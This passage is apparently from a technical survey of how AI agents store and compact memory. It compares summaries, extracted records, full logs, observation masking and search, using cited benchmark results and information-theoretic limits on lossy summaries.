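The 40% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the length of the summary. Even a fact shortened to "42 17 47.3" takes 11 characters with a separator, so a 3,000-character summary could hold only about 270 of the 2,000 facts, or 14%. A random sample of 20 facts would include about three of those on average, and eight or more only about 0.3% of the time. Zahn and Chana report a single run with 20 randomly selected facts, and do not explain how the model could answer eight questions correctly.

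In another experiment from the same paper, four models compressed facts to various lengths. At one twentieth of the original length, they answered between 0% and 5% of the questions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% even at one fifth, so its 40% at about one thirty-seventh in the other experiment is odd. The true loss at that length is probably well above 60%. Either way, the 60% figure is a poor guide to ordinary compaction, because the text being compacted rarely consists of 2,000 unrelated numbers.

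Milder compression, which halved the text, still left about 28 characters for each fact if the facts were as long as in the first experiment. That is enough for both identifiers and the value, so a model could have kept nearly everything by abbreviating. Claude Opus kept 80%, but Sonnet 4.5 kept 25%, Sonnet 4.6 kept 10% and GPT-5.4 kept none. Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss is a property of prose memory and not of any particular model. That is right when the summary has no room for the facts, but otherwise the result depends on how the model writes it.

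A model that gave priority to the constraints could probably have kept most of them, even though the summary also had to describe the work. Compressing the original 23,000 characters by a factor of 31 would leave about 740, or 37 per constraint, and "Retry limit is 7, not 3" takes only 23.

The perfect score for the records is less informative than it looks, partly because the records never went through compaction. The pharmacological facts also already had a subject, a property and a value, so storing them required no judgement. Zahn and Chana leave extracting records from conversations to future work, and they report no test of how many of the 20 constraints a model would catch if it wrote the records during the conversation.

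Storing the facts outside the prompt as plain text worked just as well. When Zahn and Chana did this and retrieved the five facts most similar to each question, the model answered every question correctly with up to 10,000 facts. Keys helped when the stored texts were nearly identical. On a set of 40 documents, arranged in groups whose members differed mainly in their values, similarity search ranked the right document first 20% of the time, and matching keys raised this to 100%.

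Keys help only if they include the detail that distinguishes one fact from another. In the paper's example, three clinical trials report different values for the same drug and target. A key made from the drug and the property measured would be identical for all three, so someone has to realize in advance that the key must include the trial. Lookup also failed for one in five questions with unusual phrasing, because the small model produced a key that didn't match. On questions that required two facts, using the records led to 15 correct answers out of 19, compared with 6 when the model had all 500 facts in its prompt.

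Zahn may also have a commercial interest in the result. The paper lists him as an independent researcher but gives a contact address at coretx.ai, which suggests a connection to a business but doesn't show what it sells. Either way, Zahn and Chana are evaluating their own design, and they argue that AI companies neglect it because it would reduce the companies' income from tokens. In the March version, they promise to release the code but don't give an address for it, so other researchers can't easily rerun the tests.

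### What extraction leaves out

Most observations don't come as a subject, a property and a value, so a model that converts ordinary text into records tends to drop whatever the format has no place for. The graph-building instructions in *G-Long* (2026) give (Speaker A, hobby, tennis) as the correct output for "I love playing tennis on weekends". The record leaves out "on weekends", so an agent relying on it could book the speaker a court on a Tuesday morning.

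Studies of real systems have found this kind of loss when models answer questions about what an assistant said earlier. In a test by Rusu and colleagues, a model answered 61% of these questions correctly using the graph they had built, compared with 91% using passages of the original conversation. They suspect that splitting a statement into entities destroys the wording that these questions depend on, though they tested only one small extraction model. Rasmussen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions fell from 94.6% with the full conversation to 80.4% with Zep. Zep had kept every message, but in this test the model received only extracted facts and entity descriptions.

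In *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) changed only what the system stored. Extracted records scored 16 and 22 percentage points lower than passages of the original conversation on two sets of questions, even though each record included a short quotation. An attributes most of the gap to lost wording rather than to structure itself. Records did better when An planted facts that matched the record types exactly. On questions that combined several of these facts, the records scored 81%, while the best system using original text scored 56%. Zahn and Chana's pharmacological facts are much more like these planted facts than like conversation.

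One way to preserve more detail is to add fields to the format. *DimMem* (2026) has fields for time, location, reason and purpose, so it could record "on weekends" under time. But if the speaker adds "unless it's windy", the designer needs a field for conditions, or the model has to use a free-text field. *ContextFact* (2026) relies more on instructions. It tells the model to preserve specific actions, quoted wording and the scope of personal statements, but to omit questions that only seek information. An agent may therefore remember a train's departure time but not that the user asked about it.

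A second pass over the conversation could recover missed details. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) reports that extracting more facts in a single pass doesn't solve the problem, and proposes that the agent return to the dialogue to fill in gaps and remove invented facts. An's second pass, which looked mainly for missed entities and implied connections, made almost no difference. The method in *Beyond Static Summarization* is more thorough, so it might still work.

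Other designs link each record to its source. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) combines a triple with a full sentence and the range of turns it came from. *MemORAI* (2026) adds the number of the source message to each triple, so that a reader can check "An works at Apple" against what An wrote. If the model extracted no record from a remark, no link leads back to it, and the agent can find it only by searching the conversation.

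Structured memory can avoid this problem if the system keeps the original text alongside the records. One study found no detectable loss of accuracy from adding records to the original passages, and AriGraph could not follow a recipe without its stored descriptions. The records can supply current values, dates and links, while the text preserves details that the designers did not plan for.

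## The case for keeping the original record

Summaries and structured records both require someone to guess what people will ask later, as in the invoicing example. An agent can avoid guessing by keeping the original record (its complete log) and using summaries or graphs only to find things in it.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) state the principle in *What to Keep, What to Forget*: "Never discard irreversibly what you cannot re-derive cheaply." Suppose two memory systems give the model equally long texts, but only one can retrieve what it left out. Their answers can differ only when a question depends on omitted material, and then the system that can retrieve it has the advantage. This comparison leaves out the resources the archive requires and assumes that the agent finds the right passage.

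Colaco and Lahjouji also ran a small test in which a model read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts from it. When the model kept replacing its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of them. When it could search an archive of the original pieces, it recalled about 95%, regardless of how often compaction occurred. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and probably wrote poor summaries, so the size of the gap is not a reliable guide to current agents.

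### Storing every turn and searching it

The simplest design saves each message as it arrives and searches them all when a question is asked. *MemMachine* (2026) treats these raw messages as the ground truth for factual questions and audits. Other designs combine this log with compaction. *ACM* (2026) gives the agent a tool that replaces a stretch of history with a numbered summary and saves the original messages, so the agent can look them up by that number.

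*LCM* (2026) saves every user message, model response and tool result in a store that nothing can modify. The model receives recent messages and summaries of older ones, and a tool can expand any summary into the messages behind it. Only sub-tasks may use this tool, because a long passage could otherwise take up too much of the main conversation. The paper acknowledges that there is no guarantee the agent will look at the original messages.

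Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared plain search of stored messages with six systems in which a model first turns the conversation into summaries, facts or linked notes. Qwen3-30B wrote the memories and answered the questions. With plain search, it received the ten messages that best matched each question. On LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about long chat histories, it answered 78.0% correctly with the best version of plain search and 64.0% with the best of the six systems. On BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 conversations, plain search's lead was much smaller, 56.2% to 53.9%.

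### Links back to the source

An agent that works mainly from notes or triples can still keep links to the original record. *Memory-R2* (2026) tags each extracted fact with the number of the conversation turn it came from. When *Thinking Ahead* (2026) merges similar facts, the merged fact keeps the identifiers of all of them. That system also stores full conversation logs but searches only the facts, so the agent can't retrieve a detail that extraction missed, even though the logs contain it.

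In *Raven* (2026), each fact links to an episode, a narrative the system composes from the conversation, so following the link leads to more generated text rather than to the conversation itself.

The source may also have changed since the agent made the link. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a system that can replace a value in the prompt with a pointer to the stored original. Before using the pointer, the system checks the object's identity, its version and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the contents that changes when the contents change. If these checks don't give enough evidence that the original can be recovered, the system puts the exact value back into the prompt.

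### Searching the record with code

Similarity search returns a few passages, so it is little help with a question about the whole log. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instead load the text into a programming environment as a variable and tell the model only its length, its opening and how to access it. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the code can call a language model on any piece, even thousands of times in a loop. The results stay in variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of anything the code prints.

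In the invoicing example, a developer might ask how often the test failed under Kolkata time. If `log` holds the 40 lines, one line of code counts the failures:

`sum("TZ=Asia/Kolkata" in line and "FAILED" in line for line in log)`

The answer is 3, and according to a similar line, there were ten runs in that zone. Only the original log preserves this rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 on four kinds of task. They compared it with an agent that summarized the text whenever its context window filled, and with OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that had the text in a file. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task where they report it.

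| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarizing agent | OpenCode with a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 64.0 | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 94.0 | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 52.0 | 56.0 ($0.43) |
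| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 4.8 | 58.0 ($0.33) |

In the first two rows, OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive method, so a file and a capable coding agent may be enough for finding things in a long text. In the last row, GPT-5 scored almost nothing even with the entire text in its context window, so it needed a way to work through the text piece by piece as well as the text itself.

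The comparison probably makes summaries look worse than they are. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write the summaries for GPT-5. When they repeated the tests with Qwen3-Coder, the recursive method led by only 44.7 to 38.0 on the research questions. They also tested long documents rather than agent logs, which may be harder to search because they contain failed attempts and outdated file contents.

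### Hiding old observations

Agents can also shorten the prompt without rewriting anything, by replacing old tool outputs with a visible placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." This is called observation masking. At turn $t$, with a window of $M$ turns, the model receives for each earlier observation $o_i$

$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \text{placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - M \\ o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - M. \end{cases}$$

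With $M = 10$, the model's context at turn 30 contains the outputs of turns 20 to 29 and placeholders for earlier outputs. It also keeps the model's own reasoning and actions in full. The agent can recover a masked output if a program saved it or if the agent can produce it again, for example by reopening a file.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The coding agent, SWE-agent, had up to 250 turns per problem, and both methods left the latest ten turns unchanged. To summarize, a model condensed 21 older turns at a time. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

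| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

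The solve rates are uncertain by three to four points in either direction, so most of the differences between masking and summaries could be due to chance. Masking cost less in four of the five cases. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate, but they mark both drops in the last row as significant, so keeping the old outputs did help that model.

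Summaries cost more partly because writing them takes extra model calls, which made up as much as 7% of the total cost. Runs with summaries also tended to be longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

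These results apply mainly to coding, where tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. An agent that mostly talks to people would save much less by hiding tool outputs. The window also needs tuning. With OpenHands, a second coding agent, masking did badly with a ten-turn window and matched summaries only after Lindenbauer and colleagues adjusted it. A masked history also still grows without limit, because the reasoning and actions remain, so the researchers tried masking first and summarizing only when a run became long. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Despite such results, summarization is still the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

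### Visible gaps and fluent summaries

Suppose the developer asks which time zone makes the test fail, and the agent's history contains the line "Previous 40 lines omitted." The agent can tell that it lacks the test results, so it has a reason to open the log. If the history instead contains the summary "The due-date test is flaky; it failed in 3 of 40 runs," which is accurate but gives no sign that anything is missing, the agent may reply that the failures are random.

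*CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that agents behave this way. When the history reaches a set length, the method deletes every older tool result of more than 500 characters. It also cuts the model's reasoning to 300 characters and each tool call to a short label, such as the name of the tool and the file. At the next compaction, it discards this shortened block and starts again from the newer turns. The method does not keep the original record, but relies on the project's files, which the agent can open again.

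In one experiment, the model Kimi K2.7 ran on SWE-bench Verified with compaction at 16,000 tokens. With the full history, it reread files 10.90 times per task.

| Method | Extra rereads per task | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +2.35 | 70.3% |
| Dropping the oldest turns | +3.80 | 72.8% |
| Clearing old tool outputs, then summaries if needed | +4.68 | 71.0% |
| CliffCompaction | +5.04 | 71.3% |

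Nguyen and colleagues infer that a plausible paraphrase satisfies the agent and discourages it from going back to the source. Consistent with this, agents with summaries also opened fewer new files than agents with the full history. But a good summary would have the same effect, because an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to reread a file. The solve rates weakly favor the first explanation. Agents with summaries solved the fewest problems, both here and with a second model, GLM 5.2, but the differences were only 0.7 to 2.6 points. More rereading also didn't reliably lead to more solved problems, since dropping the oldest turns led to the most solved problems with fewer rereads than CliffCompaction. A more direct experiment would remove one necessary fact from otherwise identical summaries, mark the omission in half of them, and count how often agents went back to the source.

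Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that agents don't always look up removed text, even when the gap is visible. Their program replaced old tool outputs with short stubs, and one version also saved the originals and gave the agent a tool to recall them. Across four models, agents rarely used the tool, and it didn't improve accuracy. Perhaps they reopened files with their usual tools instead, which also shows them the current version. If so, a stored log would add little for files but could still matter for observations the agent can't repeat.

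### Cost, delay and missed passages

Cost is the usual objection to keeping everything, but search avoids most of it by giving the model only a few passages. Storing text is cheap. Most of the expense comes from having a model read it, and an agent that summarized its entire history afresh at every compaction would reread the early parts each time. Search also doesn't need a model to write memories in advance, a step that took up to several hours per conversation for the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested.

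Search postpones work until someone is waiting for an answer. Each reread adds a step, and programs that call other models can run for a long time. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs that went badly raised the average. The risk grows when the called models can make further calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that allowing further calls led to redundant ones, long delays and a surge in token use. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a version in which the programs search the text without having to call any model.

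Another objection is that models use long inputs poorly. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B up to 100,000 tokens of raw history instead of ten selected messages, its accuracy on LongMemEval-S fell from 78.0% to 22.2%. The token limit may explain part of the drop, because it cut off the oldest messages in longer histories. GPT-4o did far better with full conversations in Zep's tests, at least on questions about an assistant's earlier statements. The objection applies to loading the whole record into the prompt, and an agent can keep the record without doing that.

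The search may also miss the right passage. With a weaker search model, plain search scored 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, slightly below the best memory system. The better search model raised that score by almost 15 points with the same stored messages, but made no difference on BEAM-100K. A later search may still find a missed passage, but by then the user may have acted on the wrong answer.

### Private data kept longer

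A complete log keeps details that a summary might leave out, such as a password that a user pasted into the chat or a remark about a colleague's illness. It may keep them for years, and anyone who breaks into it can read them. A store that nothing can modify, like the one in *LCM*, also conflicts with DeChant's principle that users should be able to delete memories.

Developers can reduce the risk by encrypting the log, restricting who may search it, removing passwords before storage and deleting old entries on a schedule. Source links help with deletion, because a program can use them to find every note that came from a deleted message. But to decide what to remove and when, developers must again guess what people will need. For sensitive material, it may be better to lose a useful detail than to keep everything.

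### Observations that exist nowhere else

CliffCompaction works well in coding because the agent can usually reopen a file after its contents have been deleted from the context. Many other observations are available only once. A shopping agent that saw a price of $40 on Monday may find $55 on Thursday, and a second visit to the page can't show whether it misread the first price. The same is true of a test that fails only sometimes. The agent can rerun it with the time zone set to Kolkata, but the new run won't show what happened in run 17.

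For this reason, the principle that Colaco and Lahjouji propose is more useful than a limit on length. CliffCompaction deletes any tool result longer than 500 characters, whether it came from a file on disk or from a web page that has since changed. An agent that followed the principle could drop the file's contents but would keep its name and version, in case someone edits the file later. It would save the web page itself, with the time of the visit.

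Instructions need similar care. Nguyen and colleagues write that their method preserves users' instructions in full for two compaction windows. Their published algorithm always keeps the first user message, but it has no step for saving later ones once they are no longer among the most recent turns. If a user adds "don't touch the billing database" halfway through a task, no project file will contain that sentence unless someone writes it there. Even a complete text log may not be enough for a spoken instruction. If the speech software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", only the audio or the speaker's memory can reveal the mistake.

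## Why a summary written before the question loses information

An agent writing a summary has to guess what people will ask later, and researchers disagree about how much of the resulting information loss a better summarizer could prevent. Zahn and Chana consider the loss a property of prose memory. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write clearer summaries, which is worthwhile only if much of the loss is avoidable. Information theory shows that some loss is unavoidable, but current agents often lose far more than they have to.

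Imagine two agents that each run the due-date test 40 times. In the first agent's log, all three failures occur under Kolkata time, and in the second's they all occur under UTC. Both agents write, "The due-date test is flaky; it failed in 3 of 40 runs." If a developer asks which time zone to set, a model that reads only this sentence has no basis for answering differently in the two cases, so any answer it gives is wrong for at least one of them. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about lossy summaries in general in *KVMem*. A writer who doesn't know what later steps will need can't guarantee that a summary preserves it.

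### The most a summary can hold

Liu and colleagues describe the problem with three variables. The state $s$ is what the agent needs to know but can't observe directly, such as the time zone that triggers the bug. The history $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done, and the memory $m$ is a summary of that history. They form a chain:

$$s \rightarrow h \rightarrow m.$$

The memory depends on the state only through the history, because the summarizer has no other source of information about the time zone. The data-processing inequality then says that

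$$I(s;m) \le I(s;h),$$

where $I(s;m)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which reading $m$ reduces uncertainty about $s$. In other words, a summary can't tell the agent more about the task than the history did.

Suppose the four time zones are Kolkata, Tokyo, New York and UTC, and exactly one triggers the bug, with each equally likely at first. Identifying that zone takes two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A log that shows failures under Kolkata time provides both bits. The summary "The test fails in one of the Asian time zones" provides one bit, and "The test is flaky" provides none.

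An agent with the full log can base its actions on $P(s \mid h)$, the probability of each state given the history. With only a summary, it has to use what Liu and colleagues call the summary-induced belief:

$$P(s \mid m) = \sum_h P(s \mid h)\,P(h \mid m).$$

This is an average over every history that could have produced the same summary. Each possible log would identify one zone with certainty, but "The test is flaky" fits all four zones equally well, so the agent can only assign each a 25% chance.

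The inequality limits what a summary contains, but a model may still make better use of a summary than of the full text. Liu and colleagues compare models on questions about texts of up to 3.5 million tokens. At 896,000 tokens, a small model with the whole text in its prompt answered no questions correctly. MemAgent, a system of similar size that reads the text in pieces and keeps rewriting a memory of about 1,000 tokens, answered 74% correctly. Liu and colleagues raised this to 80% by also rewarding memories that left the model less uncertain about its progress and what it still needed to find out, so some of MemAgent's loss was avoidable. But MemAgent sees the question before it starts reading, so it can safely discard whatever doesn't bear on it, which an agent that compacts its history in the middle of a task usually can't do.

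### When nothing useful is lost

A summary $m$ is sufficient if it supports the same belief about the state $s$ as the full history $h$, so that $P(s \mid m) = P(s \mid h)$. The sentence "The due-date test fails only when the time zone is Asia/Kolkata" is sufficient for deciding which time zone to set, but not for deciding how many times to repeat the test, which depends on how often it fails in that zone.

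An agent can also manage with less, since it needs to choose a good action and doesn't always need an exact belief. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives a precise condition for this. Let $\Delta_q(h,a)$ be how much worse action $a$ is than the best available action, given question $q$ and history $h$. A set $C$ of histories can share one memory, with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, exactly when there is an action $a$ such that

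$$\Delta_q(h,a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in C.$$

For example, a developer might have time to run the test in only two time zones. If the summary narrows the cause to Kolkata or UTC, she loses nothing, because she can try both. If it also leaves Tokyo open, she may miss the bug whichever two she picks. The summary can therefore be the same for any two of these histories without making her miss the bug, but not for all three.

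Histories that look alike can require different actions. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the paper found that the similarity of descriptions was barely better than chance at predicting which pieces of evidence were compatible. Retrieval based on description found 66% of the evidence needed, while the paper's own method, which separates histories that require different answers, found 83%.

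The condition is hard to apply to a summary written in advance because it assumes a known question. The paper's method is also given the question before it selects which part of memory to use. A summary that will replace the history has to be safe for every question someone may ask. Even for a single question with the value of every action known, deciding whether a given number of memory states is enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

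### The price of not knowing the question

Suppose each of the 40 runs passes or fails at random, like a coin toss, and someone will later ask about one of them. If the agent knows the question will be about run 17, it needs to store only one bit, but if the question could be about any run, it needs 40 bits to be sure of answering correctly. With fewer bits, two different logs would have the same summary, and the agent would answer wrongly for one of them when asked about a run where they differ.

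Regular histories take less space to store. If exactly three of 40 runs failed, there are only 9,880 possible logs, and 14 bits are enough to tell them apart. Most working histories are regular and repetitive, so a short summary can often preserve more than its length suggests.

Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a summary written without knowing the question needs roughly $H(Q)$ extra bits. $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the question, the average number of bits needed to specify which question was asked. If the question is about one of 40 equally likely runs, that is about 5.3 bits. But in the coin-toss example, not knowing the question requires 39 extra bits, so their estimate can be far too low.

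### Compaction as a one-way message

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) give a better way to calculate the loss. They model compaction as two games against an adversary who represents whatever the agent will need later. In each game, the adversary first chooses the items in the history, such as error messages and instructions.

In the selection game, the agent keeps a subset of these items whose total size fits a budget. In the generation game, it may write any message that fits, including new sentences or a code, and a second procedure answers from that message. The question comes only afterwards, either from a known distribution or from the adversary, who chooses it without seeing what the agent kept. Deleting old tool outputs is selection, and the summaries of Codex and Gemini CLI are generation. Claude Code combines the two.

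Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the generation game is equivalent to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. Alice has the history and Bob has the question. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his question, and he must answer using that message, without replying to her. The smallest memory that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. Decades of results about one-way communication therefore apply to compaction. If Alice needs at least 10,000 bits, no future summarizer can manage with fewer. But a proof that 10,000 bits are enough doesn't show that a language model could write or read the necessary code.

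A summary made by selecting items to keep can need more space than one made by rewriting them. Suppose there are $n$ possible items, each $\log_2 n$ bits long, and the question is which of them occurred. A generated message can use one bit per possible item, or $n$ bits. A selection algorithm has to keep the items themselves. There are as many possible selections as possible histories, so an algorithm that never makes a mistake must use every selection, each for a different history. The selection that contains all $n$ items can come only from the history in which all of them occurred, so the budget must allow for $n \log_2 n$ bits. With 1,024 possible items, rewriting needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240.

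This shows that the best possible rewriting can beat the best possible deletion, but not that ordinary summaries can, since the rewritten message here is a string of ones and zeros. In the coding tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues, hiding old outputs did about as well as summarizing them.

An agent could avoid the problem by summarizing the full history again for each question, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that this would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, each question would cost $13, with $8 for reading 800,000 tokens and $5 for writing a 100,000-token summary. Writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Caching could reduce the reading cost, and a summary written for one question could be much shorter. At 2,000 tokens, it would cost 10 cents and take half a minute to write, though the model would still have to read the history. Searching the history avoids most of that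 reading, so an agent can still wait for the question without summarizing everything again.

### A membership test with a known limit

Tirmazi and colleagues used set membership to measure how far a real summarizer falls short, because the task's minimum memory size is known. The task is to decide whether an item belongs to a recorded set. For example, a developer might ask whether a codebase uses a particular outdated function.

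A Bloom filter is a compact way to answer these questions. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add an item, a program uses several hash functions to convert it into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item later, the program calculates the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the item was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, although other items may have set the same bits.

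For a false-positive rate of $\varepsilon$, a Bloom filter needs about $1.44 \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per item. At 1%, this comes to

$$1.44 \times \log_2 100 \approx 9.6 \text{ bits per item},$$

or about 18 kilobytes for 15,000 items. For arbitrary items, no filter that never misses a stored one can use less than about 12.5 kilobytes. The 15,000 web addresses in the experiment took up about 910 kilobytes as text, around 50 times as much as the Bloom filter would.

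Tirmazi and colleagues gave the addresses to Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8. In the prompt, they told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether an address was in the set, and that it should use whatever representation would minimize errors. They then asked 200 questions, half about addresses in the set and half about others, and repeated the experiment with three random samples.

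The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it got only 2% wrong, so the compaction caused the errors. The summaries contained general descriptions of the set, mentioning fake PayPal pages and sites about Canadian hockey, and a note that they couldn't include every address.

Each summary was about 1,800 characters long, a tenth of the size of the 18-kilobyte filter. A Bloom filter as small as the summary would make mistakes about 32% of the time, and the theoretical minimum for a filter that never misses a stored item is about 26%. Roughly half of the summarizer's errors were therefore unavoidable at that length. But the prompt didn't limit length, so a longer summary might have done better.

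The kind of error also varied with the summary. With one, the model rejected 97% of the addresses that were in the set, and with another it accepted 48% of those that weren't. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a similar trade-off in what a model memorizes during training. A model with too little space can forget less only by accepting more false items.

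### How far this applies to ordinary work

Ordinary work rarely depends on remembering 15,000 arbitrary strings. Tirmazi and colleagues present the experiment as a snapshot of one service on one task, and note that other models or prompts may do better. The task is also unusually hard for prose, because an 1,800-character summary could list only about 30 addresses at roughly 61 characters each. To do much better, the model would have to write a code like a Bloom filter and later decode it, and nobody knows whether language models can do that reliably. An agent with file access could save the list and search it.

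In their other, more realistic example, an agent scans a project and records the outside packages it depends on. Later, a user asks whether any of them appear on a new list of packages with known security flaws. Since the list could name any package, the agent has to remember the whole set. For $N$ dependencies out of $U$ possible packages, this takes at least $N \log_2(U/N)$ bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues warn that this may be too much for large projects, but typical projects need little memory. A project with 1,000 dependencies out of about 4 million packages needs at least 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. Written out as names, the list might be ten times as long and would still fit easily in a modern context window. If the summary leaves the list out, the cause is the summarizer's choice of what to keep. The same is true of users' instructions. In Zahn and Chana's test, the summary had room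 for all 20 project constraints but lost more than half of them.

### Deciding which errors matter

When a summary can't preserve everything, someone has to decide which errors are acceptable. Rate-distortion theory treats this as the problem of minimizing the expected harm from the memory's errors (the distortion) within a given memory size (the rate).

Suppose a summary has room for only one of two details, the failing time zone or the instruction never to touch the billing database. The agent has a 20% chance of needing the time zone, and without it a developer would spend $50 worth of time running the tests again. The agent has only a 1% chance of reaching a step where the instruction matters, but a mistake there would cost $100,000. Leaving out the time zone therefore has an expected cost of $10, and leaving out the instruction has an expected cost of $1,000. The summary should keep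 the instruction, but a summarizer that keeps whatever seems most likely to come up would keep the time zone instead.

The theory can also separate unavoidable loss from poor summarizing. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) converts a document into questions and answers, then calculates the smallest summary size that would achieve each level of distortion. The gap between these minimums and a real summarizer's results shows how much the summarizer could improve. However, the result depends on the questions. If none of them were about instructions, a summary that had lost every instruction would still score well.

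### Reversible and irreversible memory

A memory is reversible if the agent can recover what the summary left out. An archive of the full log holds $h$ itself, so the agent can wait until it knows the question to choose what to read. In the coin-toss example, it can look up run 17 and give the model one result instead of 40.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to compaction. When a new request arrives, its method selects relevant blocks of the stored history without an extra model call, and keeps each tool call together with its result. Chai and colleagues store the numbers the model computed while reading the history, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the text. On a set of long coding tasks, the method raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. When the storage for these numbers fills up,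 the system goes back to summarizing older history as text, and whatever those summaries leave out may be lost permanently.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of times an agent irreversibly summarizes its memory. In their small test, recall was lowest when the agent summarized most often. This fits the prediction but doesn't establish how fast errors grow.

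### The same limits for structured memory

These limits also apply to structured memory. The message in the generation game can consist of table rows or triples, and a graph extracted from a conversation can't contain more information about the task than the conversation did. When structured memory does much better than a summary, it may simply be larger, as it was in the experiment with 2,000 facts.

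Colaco and Lahjouji derive a minimum error rate that covers notes and graphs alike. If $B$ is the size of the memory in bits, $H(Y \mid Q)$ the average information in an answer and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible answers, the chance of an error is at least

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

This limit is correct but rarely useful, because it has an effect only when the memory is smaller than a single answer. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits, and two characters of plain text take up 16. Tirmazi and colleagues' approach gives stronger limits because it accounts for every question the memory might have to answer.

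Structured memory can still make better use of limited space when its designer knows what people will ask. A Bloom filter is an extreme case, built for a single type of question. With 18 kilobytes, it can recognize 15,000 addresses with few mistakes, but it can't list them or describe what they have in common. If someone asked what kinds of sites were in the set, the model's 1,800-character summary would be far more useful.

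## How lost information is measured

Tirmazi and colleagues use a Bloom filter as a reference point for one artificial task, but nobody can calculate how much memory an agent needs for an ordinary week of work, so researchers estimate the loss indirectly. They question a model that has only the memory, compare stored entries with a list of what the agent should have kept, try to reconstruct deleted text, or check whether the agent performs worse.

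### Probe questions

Probe questions are questions about the original record that a model must answer using only the memory. Zahn and Chana measure fact recall this way, as the share of the original facts that a model can still state correctly. Probes catch losses that a reader might overlook. In one of their examples, a summary describes the cancer drug erlotinib as working against several related enzymes. The summary reads well, but a question about the dose needed to block one of those enzymes would show that the numbers are missing.

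A wrong answer doesn't show where the fact was lost. In the invoicing example, suppose a tester writes six questions from the log and the developer's messages before looking at the agent's notes. For each question, the tester then checks whether the notes contain the fact, whether the search returned it, and how the model answered.

| Question | In the notes? | Retrieved? | Model's answer | Diagnosis |
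|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which time zone makes the test fail? | Yes | Yes | Kolkata (right) | No failure |
| How many of the 40 runs failed? | Yes | Yes | 3 (right) | No failure |
| How many runs used Kolkata time? | No | No | 10 (right) | Never written, but guessed |
| What due date did run 17 expect? | No | No | "Not recorded" | Never written |
| Which database must the agent leave alone? | Yes | No | "None" (wrong) | Written but not retrieved |
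| When does the client need the fix? | Yes | Yes | 10 April (wrong) | Retrieved but not used |

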